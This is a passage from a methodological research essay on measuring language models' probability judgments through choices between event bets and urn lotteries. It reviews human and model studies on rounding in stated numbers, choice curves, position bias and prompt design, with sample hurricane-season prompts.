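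Otherwise the experimenter has to add comparison events. In the rainfall example, the model's credence in more than 85 mm is 0.25. If the model is indifferent between a bet on the bill and a bet on more than 85 mm of rain, its credence in the bill is also 0.25. Rainfall then replaces the urn. But politics and weather are different sources of uncertainty, so a preference for betting on one of them will distort the model's answer, much as it would with a lottery.

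Quantities that come in whole numbers cause a smaller problem. A model might prefer betting on more than fourteen named storms to betting on fourteen or fewer, and prefer betting on fifteen or fewer to betting on more than fifteen. The median is then fifteen storms, but no boundary makes the two bets exchangeable.

Errors also carry over from one stage to the next. Suppose a stray choice leads the experimenter to put the median at 65 mm, when the model's credence in less than 65 mm is really 0.55. The model will split that 0.55 in half, so its credence below the supposed lower quartile is 0.275. It will also split the remaining 0.45, so its credence below the supposed upper quartile is 0.775. The five-point error in the median has moved both quartiles by two and a half points in the same direction, and the quartile choices can introduce further errors. Decision analysts in the 1970s usually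 stopped at the quartiles for this reason.

A good way to check the median is to have the model split the range between the quartiles into two equally likely parts. If the median was wrongly set at 65 mm, the new boundary would come out at about 62.5 mm, and the difference would expose the mistake. Offering a bet that the rainfall will fall between the quartiles and a bet that it will fall outside them can reveal an error in a quartile, but not one in the median. The model has already made the two parts below the median equally likely, and the two parts above it equally likely, so the inside and the outside balance wherever the median is.

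As with an adjusted series of lotteries, a chooser who notices that later bets depend on its earlier answers may gain by answering falsely. If it first bets on the less likely side, the boundary moves further from the median, so the next choice includes a more likely event to bet on. With a language model, making each choice in a fresh context again prevents this.

### How consistent people's answers are

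Abdellaoui and colleagues used the method with 62 students and three quantities: the change in the French stock index, the temperature in Paris, and the temperature in a remote foreign city that differed from student to student. All the bets concerned a single day about three months later and paid 1,000 euros. The bets were hypothetical for half the students, but for the others the experimenters played out one choice by one randomly selected student. This gave six cases, one for each quantity with each half of the students.

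When the experimenters searched for the median a second time, the two sets of answers correlated above 0.85 for every quantity, and their averages never differed significantly. The experimenters also had students split the range between the quartiles again. These answers correlated above 0.9 with the first median in all but one case, and the averages differed significantly only for the foreign temperature with hypothetical bets. Students chose bets on the lowest and highest eighths of the range about equally often.

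These are good results, but the tests mostly compared group averages, in which one student's error can cancel another's. The experimenters also compared how much each student would accept in place of a bet on an outcome below the median and a bet on an outcome above it. The averages again agreed, but the correlations were only about 0.5 or higher.

*Do Monetary Incentives and Chained Questions Affect the Validity of Risk Estimates* (Cerroni, Notaro and Shaw, 2011) reported worse results from a stricter test. The experimenters recruited 80 people outside supermarkets in Trento, Italy, and asked them about plant disease and pesticide residues in the region's apples in 2030. Once a person had treated two parts of a range as equally likely, the experimenters offered sure payments from 0 to 100 euros in place of a bet on each part. They counted the estimate as valid only if the person switched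 to the sure payment at the same amount for both bets.

Some people answered all the questions about one quantity before going on to the next, so they could see how each question followed from the last. For others, the experimenters hid this by mixing the three quantities. Some people in each group could win money. The percentages of valid estimates were:

| | Order visible | Order hidden |
|---|---|---|
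| Hypothetical bets | 21.6% | 29.9% |
| Chance of real payment | 26.3% | 39.1% |

The experimenters offered only five payments above zero, so someone who switched at random would pass about a fifth of the time. Even the best group passed only about twice as often.

Cerroni, Notaro and Shaw (2012), in the published version of the work, *Eliciting and estimating valid subjective probabilities*, attribute the best group's success to its members not noticing that the questions were linked. But hiding the order also seemed to help people with hypothetical bets, who had nothing to gain by answering falsely. Mixing the quantities may have kept people more attentive, or the difference may be chance, since each group had only 16 to 23 members. The experimenters also couldn't wait until 2030 to settle the bets, so they paid according to what scientists currently predicted. A careful subject should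 therefore have bet on the scientists' prediction instead of on what would happen to the apples.

Abdellaoui and colleagues report a different kind of inconsistency in Baillon's experiment, where people underestimated the probability of a range described in one piece compared with one described in several. "Between 40 and 85 mm" may therefore seem less likely than "below 40 mm or above 85 mm" even to someone whose quartiles are 40 and 85. This could violate the method's assumption that credences in the parts add up to the credence in the whole. The experimenter can reduce the problem by describing every bet as one unbroken range.

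Moving a boundary may also be harder than judging a fixed event. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* had people compare uncertain quantities with a probability wheel, a disk whose colored sectors represent known chances. People did slightly better and were a little faster when the amount stayed fixed and the chance varied than the reverse. Most also preferred the fixed-amount method.

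### Asking a model which answer it is more confident of

The closest work on language models compares separate questions instead of parts of one range. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, had a model answer a set of multiple-choice questions. They then showed it two of the questions with its answers and asked which one it was more confident it had answered correctly. They wanted an alternative to stated probabilities, which can be too coarse to separate good answers from bad ones. In earlier work, GPT-4 had given a confidence of 0.9 for half of the questions across 12 datasets.

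Shrivastava and colleagues turned the comparisons into scores with methods used to rank players in games. One of these, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each question a positive score *s* and assumes that the language model picks question *i* over question *j* with probability *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). They used the scores that best fit all the choices. The other two methods were Elo ratings, which are used in chess, and TrueSkill, which also tracks how uncertain each score is. All three can handle comparisons that conflict, as when a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

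The experiment covered five models from 2023 and 2024 and 14 datasets. To judge the scores, Shrivastava and colleagues measured how accurate a model would be if it answered only the questions it was most confident about, averaged over every possible cutoff. On this measure, the comparisons beat stated probabilities for all five models, by 6.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 405B and 1.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also beat a method that combines several sampled answers and stated probabilities, except on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the two were nearly equal. Having GPT-4o reason before choosing lowered its result slightly, from 87.2% to 86.8%. Hiding its own answers from it lowered the result to 81.9%.

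But this measure depends only on the order of the scores. It would be the same if the true credences ran from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.90 to 0.95. In the Bradley-Terry model, multiplying every score by ten changes none of the predicted choices, so we can't tell from the choices which set of scores is right. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a broader family of ranking models in which the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to every score makes no difference either. The gaps between scores reflect how consistently the language model prefers one question to another. Two credences that are close together will get very different scores if the language model's choices contain little noise.

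Shrivastava and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the lowest in each set became 0 and the highest became 1. The results look like probabilities, but they depend on which other questions are in the set. For example, three questions with Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 3 and 9 would get rescaled scores of 0, 0.25 and 1. If the experimenter adds an easier question with a score of 27, the original three become 0, 0.08 and 0.31, although the model is no less confident of them.

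This matters when researchers compare the scores with accuracy. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on questions about 37 programming languages. It rescaled Elo and TrueSkill scores in the same way, and treated a score above a model's accuracy as overconfidence. Weak models looked overconfident and strong models sometimes looked underconfident, but the rescaling could produce that pattern by itself. If a model's ratings spread evenly around their average, its average score will be about 0.5 whether it gets 30% or 90% of the questions right. The finding that models were more overconfident in rarer languages doesn't rest on the rescaled scores alone, because the models' stated probabilities also showed it.

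Even the ranking may be unreliable when the items have little in common. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* compared questions from the same dataset. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025) had GPT-4o compare how likely different statements were, each given its own passage. The comparisons offered no significant benefit over asking for probabilities directly. GPT-4o was more accurate when the probabilities were far apart, but comparing two unrelated passages took about as much reasoning as scoring each one. Models may also favor whichever item comes first. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which ranks texts by quality, corrects for this position bias before fitting the scores.

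The exchangeability method can put numbers on credences because the credences in the parts of a range add up to 1. Credences in the answers to separate questions have no fixed sum, so a ranking of them needs outside reference points. An experimenter could add lotteries with chances of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and have the model choose between these and bets on its answers. An answer that ranked between the 60% and 70% lotteries would have a matching probability between 0.6 and 0.7.

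## Writing the choice, and whether it avoids the faults of stated numbers

The main reason to have a model choose between bets is that the probabilities it writes have known faults. These probabilities cluster on round numbers, change with the format of the question, and may only be the figures that usually go with words such as "likely". Whether a choice avoids these faults depends on how the model makes it, which the wording of the prompt partly influences.

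### The faults of stated numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models answer questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and give their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. Between 89% and 97% of each model's numbers were multiples of five, although only about a fifth of the numbers on the scale are. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Easy questions don't explain this clustering, since Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and got about a fifth of those wrong.

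When Dai and Wang changed the scale to run from 0 to 73, 71% to 83% of the numbers were still multiples of five. On that scale 50 means a probability of about 68%, so round numbers no longer stand for round probabilities. The models seem to be biased toward the numerals themselves. Sampling at a temperature of 1 made little difference, as 88% of GPT-5.2's numbers were still multiples of five. *Always Tell Me The Odds* also describes model estimates as coarse and biased toward common numbers. Models could have learned this bias from people. According to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), typical human forecasters favor multiples of 10%, while the best ones often use single percentage points.

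The choice of scale matters too. Dai and Wang found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20, which has one step for each multiple of five that the models already favored. But Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that smaller scales increased the error on problems where Bayes's rule gives the correct probability. Both results can be true, because confidence ratings on a coarse scale can rank answers well even if each rating is some distance from the correct probability.

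Jhang also had models give several candidate probabilities for each problem, sometimes with a weight for each. Asking for weights increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points because it changed the candidates that the models wrote. Using the weights to average the same candidates, rather than ignoring them, changed the error by only about 0.05 points. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports a larger discrepancy, on ten-choice questions that its models mostly got wrong. The confidence the models wrote was on average 25 to 60 points higher than the confidence in their token probabilities.

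A subtler problem is that a model might judge an event likely and then write the number that usually accompanies "likely" in its training text. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of eleven expressions stands for. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but gave most of them higher probabilities. "Possible" averaged about 51%, compared with 37% in earlier studies of people. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent from run to run but increased the differences between models.

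Petridis and colleagues then gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original on average. Four small models were off by more than 25 points and would have done better by always answering 50. The test used 26 different starting numbers, and the models answered with between 8 and 23 different numbers. If a model forms its opinion in words, it may lose much of the detail before it writes any number.

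### The case for choosing

Suppose a model's credence in more than fifteen named storms is 0.73, but it writes "75%" every time someone asks. Repeating the question won't reveal the difference. The experimenter can instead offer the model a choice between the event bet and lotteries with chances of 71%, 72%, 74% and 76%. The model answers each choice with "A" or "B", so it doesn't have to write a number it might round. If it acts on its credence, it will prefer the event bet to the first two lotteries and the last two lotteries to the event bet, which puts its matching probability between 0.72 and 0.74.

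A choice also gives the model no scale to misread. When Petridis and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 nano what probability "impossible" stands for, it reversed the scale and answered 90% in at least one run.

Choosing should also reduce the effect of anchoring, in which a number in the question pulls an estimate toward itself. Suppose a model's credence is 60%, and its estimate moves a quarter of the way toward the lottery's stated chance. An 80% lottery raises the estimate to only 65%, so the model still takes the lottery. If the lottery's chance is 40%, the estimate falls to 55% and the model still takes the event bet. The estimate never crosses the lottery's chance, so the matching probability stays at 60%. Anchoring does make the two options seem closer, which may make the choices noisier.

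Models' use of round numbers alone is a weaker reason to replace stated numbers with choices than it seems, because an experimenter can sometimes correct for the rounding by averaging repeated answers. If a model writes "70%" in 40% of runs and "75%" in the rest, the average is 73%. *Always Tell Me The Odds* does something similar within a single run. It trains a model to spread its token probabilities over ranges of values, then averages the values, weighted by those probabilities. But averaging repeated answers recovers the credence only if the model alternates between round numbers in the right proportions, and it doesn't help if the model writes "75%" every time.

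### How a choice can inherit a number

A model that reasons before choosing may work out a probability for the event and compare the lottery's chance with it. For instance, it can write that the event has about a 75% chance, note that the urn offers 74%, and take the event bet. If it does this every time, its choices will be perfectly consistent and will put the matching probability at 0.75. This measurement misses the credence of 0.73, just as the stated probability did, but looks more precise.

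The written number may also vary between runs. Suppose the model's reasoning arrives at 70% in 45 runs out of 100, at 75% in 30 runs and at 80% in 25, and that it then takes whichever option has the higher chance. Its choices would be:

| Lottery's chance | Runs in which the model takes the lottery |
|---|---|
| 69% | 0 |
| 71% | 45 |
| 74% | 45 |
| 76% | 75 |
| 79% | 75 |
| 81% | 100 |

The choice curve, which plots the share of runs in which the model takes the lottery against the lottery's chance, is a staircase with steps at 70%, 75% and 80%. It passes one half at 75%, the median of the written numbers. Any model that chooses this way takes the lottery when its written number is below the lottery's chance, so its matching probability is always the median written number. The experimenter could have found the same value by asking for the probability a hundred times and taking the median.

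A model that answers immediately writes no number, but it might still use one. Or it might judge in words that the event is likely, and that "likely" is better than a 60% chance. The matching probability would then show which probability the model equates with "likely". Smolin and Wilder (2026) found in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that a single inferred belief predicts both the stated probabilities and the bets of capable models. We would expect this whether the bets follow the stated probabilities or both follow something else.

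Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, measured what such words are worth in choices. They offered models a stated chance of winning 100 dollars, from 5% to 95% in steps of ten points, or an option described only as, for example, "likely to win $100". Each model faced each pair 256 times. The figures for people in the table below come from an earlier study that asked them for numbers. Those for the models are the chances at which they switched:

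| Expression | People's stated figure | GPT-5-Mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95% | 97.5% | 97.2% | 82.7% |
| likely | 80% | 50.1% | 45.7% | 4.8% |
| possible | 60% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| unlikely | 25% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 19.9% |

Figures below 5% or above 95% lie outside the range of lotteries offered. Wang and colleagues found the switching points by drawing straight lines between neighboring results, so a figure of 2.5% apparently means that the model took the 5% lottery every time, and 97.5% means that it never took the 95% lottery.

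In the figures that Petridis and colleagues collected from other models, "possible" means a chance of about 50%. If the models here had converted the word to a similar figure and compared it with the lottery, they should have switched near 50%, but they switched below 5%. Their choices therefore didn't simply reproduce the usual figures, but that doesn't make them better measurements. The models may have avoided the vague option because it was vague, or read "possible to win" as meaning almost no chance. Qwen2.5-7B's choices implied a value for "unlikely" four times that for "likely", which no sensible reading of the words explains. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it always listed the stated chance first and left some earlier choices in the context.

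Wang and colleagues had even more trouble with longer expressions. Qwen2.5-7B preferred a 15% chance to an option described as "It's extremely certain to win $100". With another awkward phrase, the model's choice curve rose and fell several times, so it had no single switching point.

### The die game

The blog post *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game* describes an informal experiment that compared stated probabilities with bets on the same event. The prompt told each model that it was a perfectly rational gambler and offered two bets on one roll of a fair 1,024-sided die. Bet A paid 50 if the die landed on a prime number, and bet B paid a different amount if it didn't. The model had to answer with the letter of a bet and no reasoning. The experimenter varied bet B's payout to find where each model switched bets.

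There are 172 primes up to 1,024, so bet A wins 16.8% of the time. If bet B pays *b*, a gambler who puts the chance of a prime at *p* is indifferent between the bets when 50*p* = *b*(1 − *p*). A switch at payout *b* therefore implies a probability of *b* / (50 + *b*), and a gambler with the correct probability should switch at a payout of about 10.1.

The models switched at very different points. Claude Sonnet 4 kept betting against a prime until the implied probability was about 0.0001 (a payout of about 0.005). GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 acted as if primes were more common than they are, and Mistral Large's switching point varied most between attempts. Yet when asked directly for the probability, again without reasoning, all the models gave roughly the right answer.

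This result counts against the idea that a model's choices always follow the number it states. But it also counts against relying on choices instead, because these models would have bet better if they had used their stated numbers. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split. Models did well on multiple-choice questions about probability, but when they completed a text describing the same kind of situation, their next-token probabilities were often far from the true chances.

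The die game is a poor guide to matching probabilities in one respect, because it varied the payoffs instead of the chances. To choose well, a model had to multiply each chance by its payoff, which was sometimes a fraction of a cent, without writing anything down. Claude Sonnet 4 apparently just took the bet that was more likely to win, which is a mistake when the payoffs differ but the right rule when both options pay the same prize. The models are also old, and the experiment used a temperature of 0, so it can't show how their choices would have varied under ordinary sampling.

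A version with equal prizes would be easy to run. The experimenter could offer the bet on a prime against urns with 12, 15, 19 and 22 red balls out of 100. A model that knows the probability should switch from the bet to the urn between 15 and 19 red balls. Because the right answer is known and isn't a round number, the experimenter could also use the game to test a prompt before applying it to forecasts.

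### Decisions in writing the prompt

The experimenter first has to decide whether to let the model reason before it chooses. Without reasoning, the model can't write down a number and compare it with the lottery, and each call takes little compute. But the model then has to judge the event and weigh it against the lottery without writing out any steps, which it may not be able to do. Most people who want a model's forecast will let it reason, so choices made with reasoning are closer to the behavior they care about.

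In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models to choose between gambles and to give no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or a mathematical justification. Most models without special training in mathematical reasoning came closest to maximizing their expected payoff when they explained their choice in one sentence. Asking for a mathematical justification often made their choices worse. More than half of the models with such training, including GPT-5.1, chose much the same way in all three conditions.

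A compromise is to let the model reason but forbid it to write a probability. Wang and colleagues similarly let GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash reason but told them not to calculate expected values. Such a rule may handicap the model, though, and the experimenter can't enforce it if the reasoning is hidden. A better approach is to collect choices with and without reasoning and report a matching probability for each.

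The next decision is how to describe the lottery's chance. A percentage is short and clear, but it is easy to compare with a written percentage. A count of balls is more concrete. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), for example, described a 50% chance as an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls. If the urn holds 100 balls, the number of red balls equals the percentage. An urn with 41 red balls out of 65 gives a 63.1% chance, which is harder to compare with a round percentage, but a model that answers immediately may misjudge it. A physical probability wheel helps people because they can see the size of the colored sector. A text prompt has to give that size as a number, perhaps 227 degrees out of 360, so most of the advantage disappears.

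The experimenter can avoid stating the chance by listing past results. Ge and colleagues described some gambles by their chances and others by a history of 20 or 100 payoffs. The frontier reasoning models GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose much the same way with histories as with stated chances, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices changed somewhat more. The conversational models' choices changed a great deal and moved further from maximizing expected payoff. The same was true of most of the smaller open models, including those with reasoning training. The way a chance is presented therefore affects many models' choices.

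A history also makes the model infer the chance from past results, when the lottery is meant to offer a chance that the model knows. Twenty draws from an urn with 70% red balls will often give 12 or 16 red ones instead of 14. Twenty results can also only show frequencies in steps of five points, which brings back the problem of round numbers. For most purposes an urn of 100 balls is the best choice. An odd-sized urn or a history of 100 results can serve as a check on whether the matching probability depends on how the lottery is described.

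The lotteries' chances should not be round numbers. Wang and colleagues offered only chances that were multiples of five. If a model writes "75%" and is then offered a lottery with a 75% chance, the two options are tied, and it may pick whichever comes first. Offering 73% and 77% instead avoids the tie, though a model that rounds to multiples of five will still switch between them.

The prompt should define the event clearly enough to settle whether it happened, by naming a threshold, a period and a source. If the event were "a busy hurricane season", the model's choices would reflect both its credence about storms and its interpretation of "busy". The prompt should also give the current date, since a model may otherwise treat the season as already over.

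Both options must pay the same prize on the same day. A lottery that pays tomorrow has an advantage over a bet on next year's hurricanes, even for someone who thinks the two equally likely to win. Drawing the ball on the day of payment removes another small difference, because the chooser then doesn't learn the lottery's result sooner than the bet's.

Each choice needs a fresh context, and so does any stated probability used for comparison. If the model had just stated a probability in the same conversation, its choice would mostly show whether it could compare that number with the lottery's probability. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) asks for probabilities in a separate context that mentions no actions or payoffs, and averages five answers.

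### A sample prompt and its mirror image

This prompt puts those decisions together for a choice without reasoning:

> Today is 5 December 2026. You must choose one of two options. Each option pays either 100 dollars or nothing, and any payment arrives on 15 January 2028.
>
> Option A pays 100 dollars if the 2027 Atlantic hurricane season has more than fifteen named storms, according to the US National Hurricane Center's summary of the season.
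>
> Option B pays 100 dollars if a machine draws a red ball on 15 January 2028 from an urn that holds 63 red balls and 37 blue balls. Every ball is equally likely to come out.
>
> Which option do you choose? Answer with only the letter A or B.

The mirror image exchanges the two descriptions and leaves everything else in place:

> Today is 5 December 2026. You must choose one of two options. Each option pays either 100 dollars or nothing, and any payment arrives on 15 January 2028.
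>
> Option A pays 100 dollars if a machine draws a red ball on 15 January 2028 from an urn that holds 63 red balls and 37 blue balls. Every ball is equally likely to come out.
>
> Option B pays 100 dollars if the 2027 Atlantic hurricane season has more than fifteen named storms, according to the US National Hurricane Center's summary of the season.
>
> Which option do you choose? Answer with the letter A or B and nothing else.

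The event bet is listed first as option A in one version of the choice and second as option B in the other. An experimenter needs both versions because models have position bias. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models playing a simple game chose the letter listed first in about 50% to 82% of their replies. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), an indifferent model should split its choice probability evenly between the labels only if it has no bias toward the first option.

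The red and blue balls could introduce a smaller bias of the same kind. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, found that the probabilities models give to the outcomes of a random event depend on the words used for them and how common those words are. Making blue the winning color in half of the prompts would show whether the color matters here.

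The prompt has the model choose an option instead of judging which is more likely to pay. The latter would be a clearer question, but answering that would require a judgment of probability. The prompt also doesn't tell the model to be a perfectly rational gambler, since that might lead it to imitate a textbook character. If the model is meant to reason before choosing, the last sentence of the prompt can become "Think about the choice first, then write the letter A or B on the last line." An experimenter should separately count replies that contain neither letter, because leaving them out could distort the result if the model refuses more often at some lottery chances than at others.

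### Testing whether choices follow round numbers

If choices have the same faults as stated numbers, matching probabilities should bunch at round values. One test is to estimate the matching probabilities of many events and count how many are multiples of 5%. Each estimate must be accurate to within about one percentage point, because larger errors would hide the bunching.

A test that takes fewer resources is to measure where the choice curve rises. The experimenter offers lotteries whose chances end in 1, 4, 6 or 9, such as 61%, 64%, 66%, 69%, 71% and so on up to 91%. The gaps between neighboring lotteries alternate between three and two points, and every two-point gap contains a multiple of five. The two-point gaps cover 12 of the 30 points between 61% and 91%. If the models' credences don't cluster at round values, about 40% of the rise in the choice curves, added up over many events,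 should fall in these gaps. If every choice is based on a multiple of five, the whole rise should fall in them, as in the staircase above.

With 30 events, 13 lotteries, both orders and ten repetitions, the test takes 7,800 calls. The experimenter should run it once with visible reasoning and once without. The experimenter should also ask for a stated probability for each event, in separate contexts, to see how strongly the model favors round numbers when it has to write one. The events' chances should have no reason to be round, so coin tosses are unsuitable. The choice curves must also rise substantially with the lottery's chance, because a model that ignores that chance will show no bunching at round numbers either.

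If the rise is concentrated in the two-point gaps when the model reasons, but not when it answers immediately, then the reasoning is the source of the round numbers, and choices made with reasoning add little to the median stated probability. The experimenter can confirm this by reading the reasoning to see how often the model writes a probability before it chooses, and whether the choice follows from that probability. If the rise is concentrated there in both conditions, the model either uses round numbers even when it doesn't write them or reasons in hidden text. If the rise isn't concentrated there in either condition, but nearly all the stated probabilities are multiples of five, the choices recover detail that the stated numbers leave out.

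Bunching might also come from the model's credences rather than from how it chooses. A model that has read many forecasts of "a 70% chance" could have a credence of exactly 0.7. The bet on a prime number helps distinguish these explanations because its probability is 16.8%, which isn't a round number. Suppose a model's forecasts bunch. If its choices put the prime-number bet at 15% or 20%, the rounding probably happens when it chooses. If they put the bet close to 16.8%, the model can choose more finely than its forecasts suggest.

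Changing the size of the urn can show whether the model is using percentages or numbers of balls. In an urn of 90 balls, 67 red ones give a chance of 74.4% and 68 give 75.6%, so a model that compares percentages and favors 75% will switch between 67 and 68. A model that goes by the number of balls is more likely to switch around 70 red ones, a chance of 77.8%.

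## How language model choices vary near indifference

Language models rarely switch from the event bet to the lottery at one exact chance of winning the lottery. Their choices are usually steady when that chance is well above or below the matching probability, but close to it the same model may pick the bet one time and the lottery another. Every procedure for finding a matching probability ends up offering choices in that region, so an experimenter needs to know what causes the variation and which part of it more repetitions will average out.

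### The choice curve

The usual formula for a choice curve is the logistic one. Let *P* be the share of times a model picks the lottery, *q* the lottery's chance, *m* the matching probability and *s* the slope. Then

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *s*(*q* − *m*).

The left side is the log-odds of picking the lottery. It is zero when the model picks each option half the time, which happens when *q* equals *m*. The slope is the rate at which the log-odds rise with the lottery's chance. If the matching probability is 0.45, two different slopes give these shares:

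| Lottery's chance | Picks the lottery, slope 20 | Picks the lottery, slope 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 12% | 1% |
| 40% | 27% | 8% |
| 45% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 73% | 92% |
| 55% | 88% | 99% |

With a slope of 50, a few answers at lottery chances of 40% and 50% are enough to show that the matching probability lies between them, but with a slope of 20, the model chooses the lottery at 40%, and the bet at 50%, more than a quarter of the time.

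When a model answers with a single token, the log-odds of "B" over "A" equal the difference between their logits divided by the temperature. If we assume that this difference is proportional to *q* − *m*, the choice curve is logistic. In 1972, the economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula for people by supposing that they add a random disturbance to the utility of each option and choose the option with the larger total. The disturbance is a hypothesis about people, but *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, by Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster, proves that sampling a token is mathematically equivalent to this process.

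Buchanan and Foster's experiment also gives some evidence on the assumption of proportionality. Twelve models chose between two financial portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation, by answering "A" or "B" without reasoning. Seven of the models had open weights, so Buchanan and Foster could read the logits directly. They fitted the difference in logits as a linear function of the differences in return and risk. This function accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation on pairs chosen to differ widely, but only 48% to 71% on pairs drawn at random. Some of that drop is expected, because random pairs give the function less variation to explain. Still, the logistic curve is best treated as an approximation.

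An advantage worth one percentage point of return raised the log-odds of choosing the better portfolio by 1.48 in Gemma 4 31B and by 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B. At those rates, Gemma would need an advantage of 1.5 points to choose the better portfolio 90% of the time, and Llama would need 57 points.

### Four sources of variation

Random sampling can produce different answers to the same prompt. When a model answers immediately, the logistic formula describes this noise, and the temperature controls it. Halving the temperature doubles the slope but does not change the matching probability.

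Position bias gives one option an advantage because of its place or label. Suppose it adds *b* to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. The model then has two choice curves. The log-odds of picking the lottery are *s*(*q* − *m*) + *b* when the lottery comes first and *s*(*q* − *m*) − *b* when it comes second, so the curves cross one half at *m* − *b*/*s* and *m* + *b*/*s*. With a matching probability of 0.45, a slope of 20 and a bias of 1, they cross at 0.40 and 0.50:

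| Lottery's chance | Picks the lottery when it is first | Picks the lottery when it is second | Choice at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 20% | 3% | event bet |
| 38% | 40% | 8% | event bet |
| 43% | 65% | 20% | whichever is first |
| 47% | 80% | 35% | whichever is first |
| 52% | 92% | 60% | lottery |
| 57% | 97% | 80% | lottery |

At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the answer with the higher logit. That removes the noise within each layout, but position still decides every choice in which the lottery's probability is between 40% and 50%. Lowering the temperature can't narrow this range, because the range's width is 2*b*/*s* and the temperature changes *b* and *s* in the same proportion.

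The third source of variation is the prompt's wording. Rewording a prompt changes the logits, so each version can have its own matching probability, slope and position bias. At temperature zero, the model gives each version a fixed answer, but its answers can still differ between versions.

The fourth source is the chain of reasoning, which can differ from run to run. In Foster's *Do Language Models Mix?*, models played a two-player game. Foster selected and read twenty of Claude Haiku 5.5's replies, ten for each action. All twenty worked out the mix of actions that game theory prescribes. The replies that chose one action cited its larger share in that mix, while those that chose the other compared the players' joint earnings. Smolin and Wilder also study variation between reasoning chains.

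At temperature zero, a model follows the same chain of reasoning every time it gets the same prompt, but that chain need not be typical. Changing the urn from 63 red balls to 64 could lead to a different argument. An experimenter who collects forty identical answers has seen the same reasoning forty times. Temperature zero removes only the first source of variation, and it makes the other three harder to notice because the repeated answers agree.

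### Position decides the close choices

Buchanan and Foster presented each pair of portfolios twice, exchanging the two descriptions the second time. A model that chooses by content should pick the first slot in one layout and the second slot in the other. If it picks the same slot both times, position has decided the choice. They compared three kinds of pairs, with 180 pairs of each kind for each open-weight model:

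| Kind of pair | Decided by position | Range across models | Average strength of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portfolio is better on both return and risk | 0% | 0% | 6.1 |
| One has a higher return but more risk | 14% | 4% to 20% | 4.2 |
| The two are about equally good | 42% | 27% to 59% | 1.8 |

The last column gives half the difference between the log-odds in the two layouts, which cancels any constant position bias. For the third kind of pair, Buchanan and Foster used the model's fitted preferences to find portfolios of equal value.

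The 42% comes from logits, so random sampling can't explain it. The same measure needs more caution when it comes only from sampled answers, because an unbiased model that answers at random when indifferent will pick the same slot in half of all pairs.

These results are a problem for a method that works by approaching indifference. A model tested on 5% and 95% lotteries might show no position bias, and the experimenter might stop looking for it. A bisection then moves toward lotteries where position decides the choice. If the event bet always comes first and the model favors the first option, the search converges toward *m* + *b*/*s*, which is 0.50 instead of 0.45 in the example above. Repeating the search gives about 0.50 again, so the error doesn't appear as variation between runs. The first remedy is to present each pair in both orders.

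The size and direction of the bias can depend on which options are compared. On the widely differing pairs, Gemma 4 favored the second option by an average of about 0.6 logits. When both options were the same portfolio, its logits for "A" and "B" differed by more than 8 on average. Qwen3 8B favored the first option on the widely differing pairs and the second on random ones. Subtracting a bias measured on easy choices could therefore correct close ones by far too little, or in the wrong direction.

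Commercial models also favored one label when choosing between identical portfolios. Buchanan and Foster scored each model from 0, when one label gets all the probability, to 1, when the labels share it equally. GPT-4o scored 0.009, a split of about 99.5 to 0.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, at 0.836, or roughly 58 to 42. But it also had the shallowest slope, so even a small bias shifted its point of indifference a lot.

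### Whether always picking "A" expresses indifference

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) interpret this behavior differently. They asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot or seeing AI systems gain the right to own property, and required the answer "A" or "B". They propose that a model with no preference expresses its indifference by always picking the same letter, such as "A". If so, the position bias isn't overriding a hidden preference in the range where position decides the answer.

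Mazeika and colleagues' clearest example is GPT-4o's choice between 3,000 dollars and a car. It answered "A" whichever option came first. When the sum was 10,000 dollars, it took the money in both orders, and when the sum was 1,000 dollars, it took the car in both orders. They also fitted a utility to each outcome. Across many models, these utilities predicted choices better when the fit averaged the two orders, so that "always A" counted as a 50–50 split. On close choices, GPT-4o leaned toward "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet toward "B".

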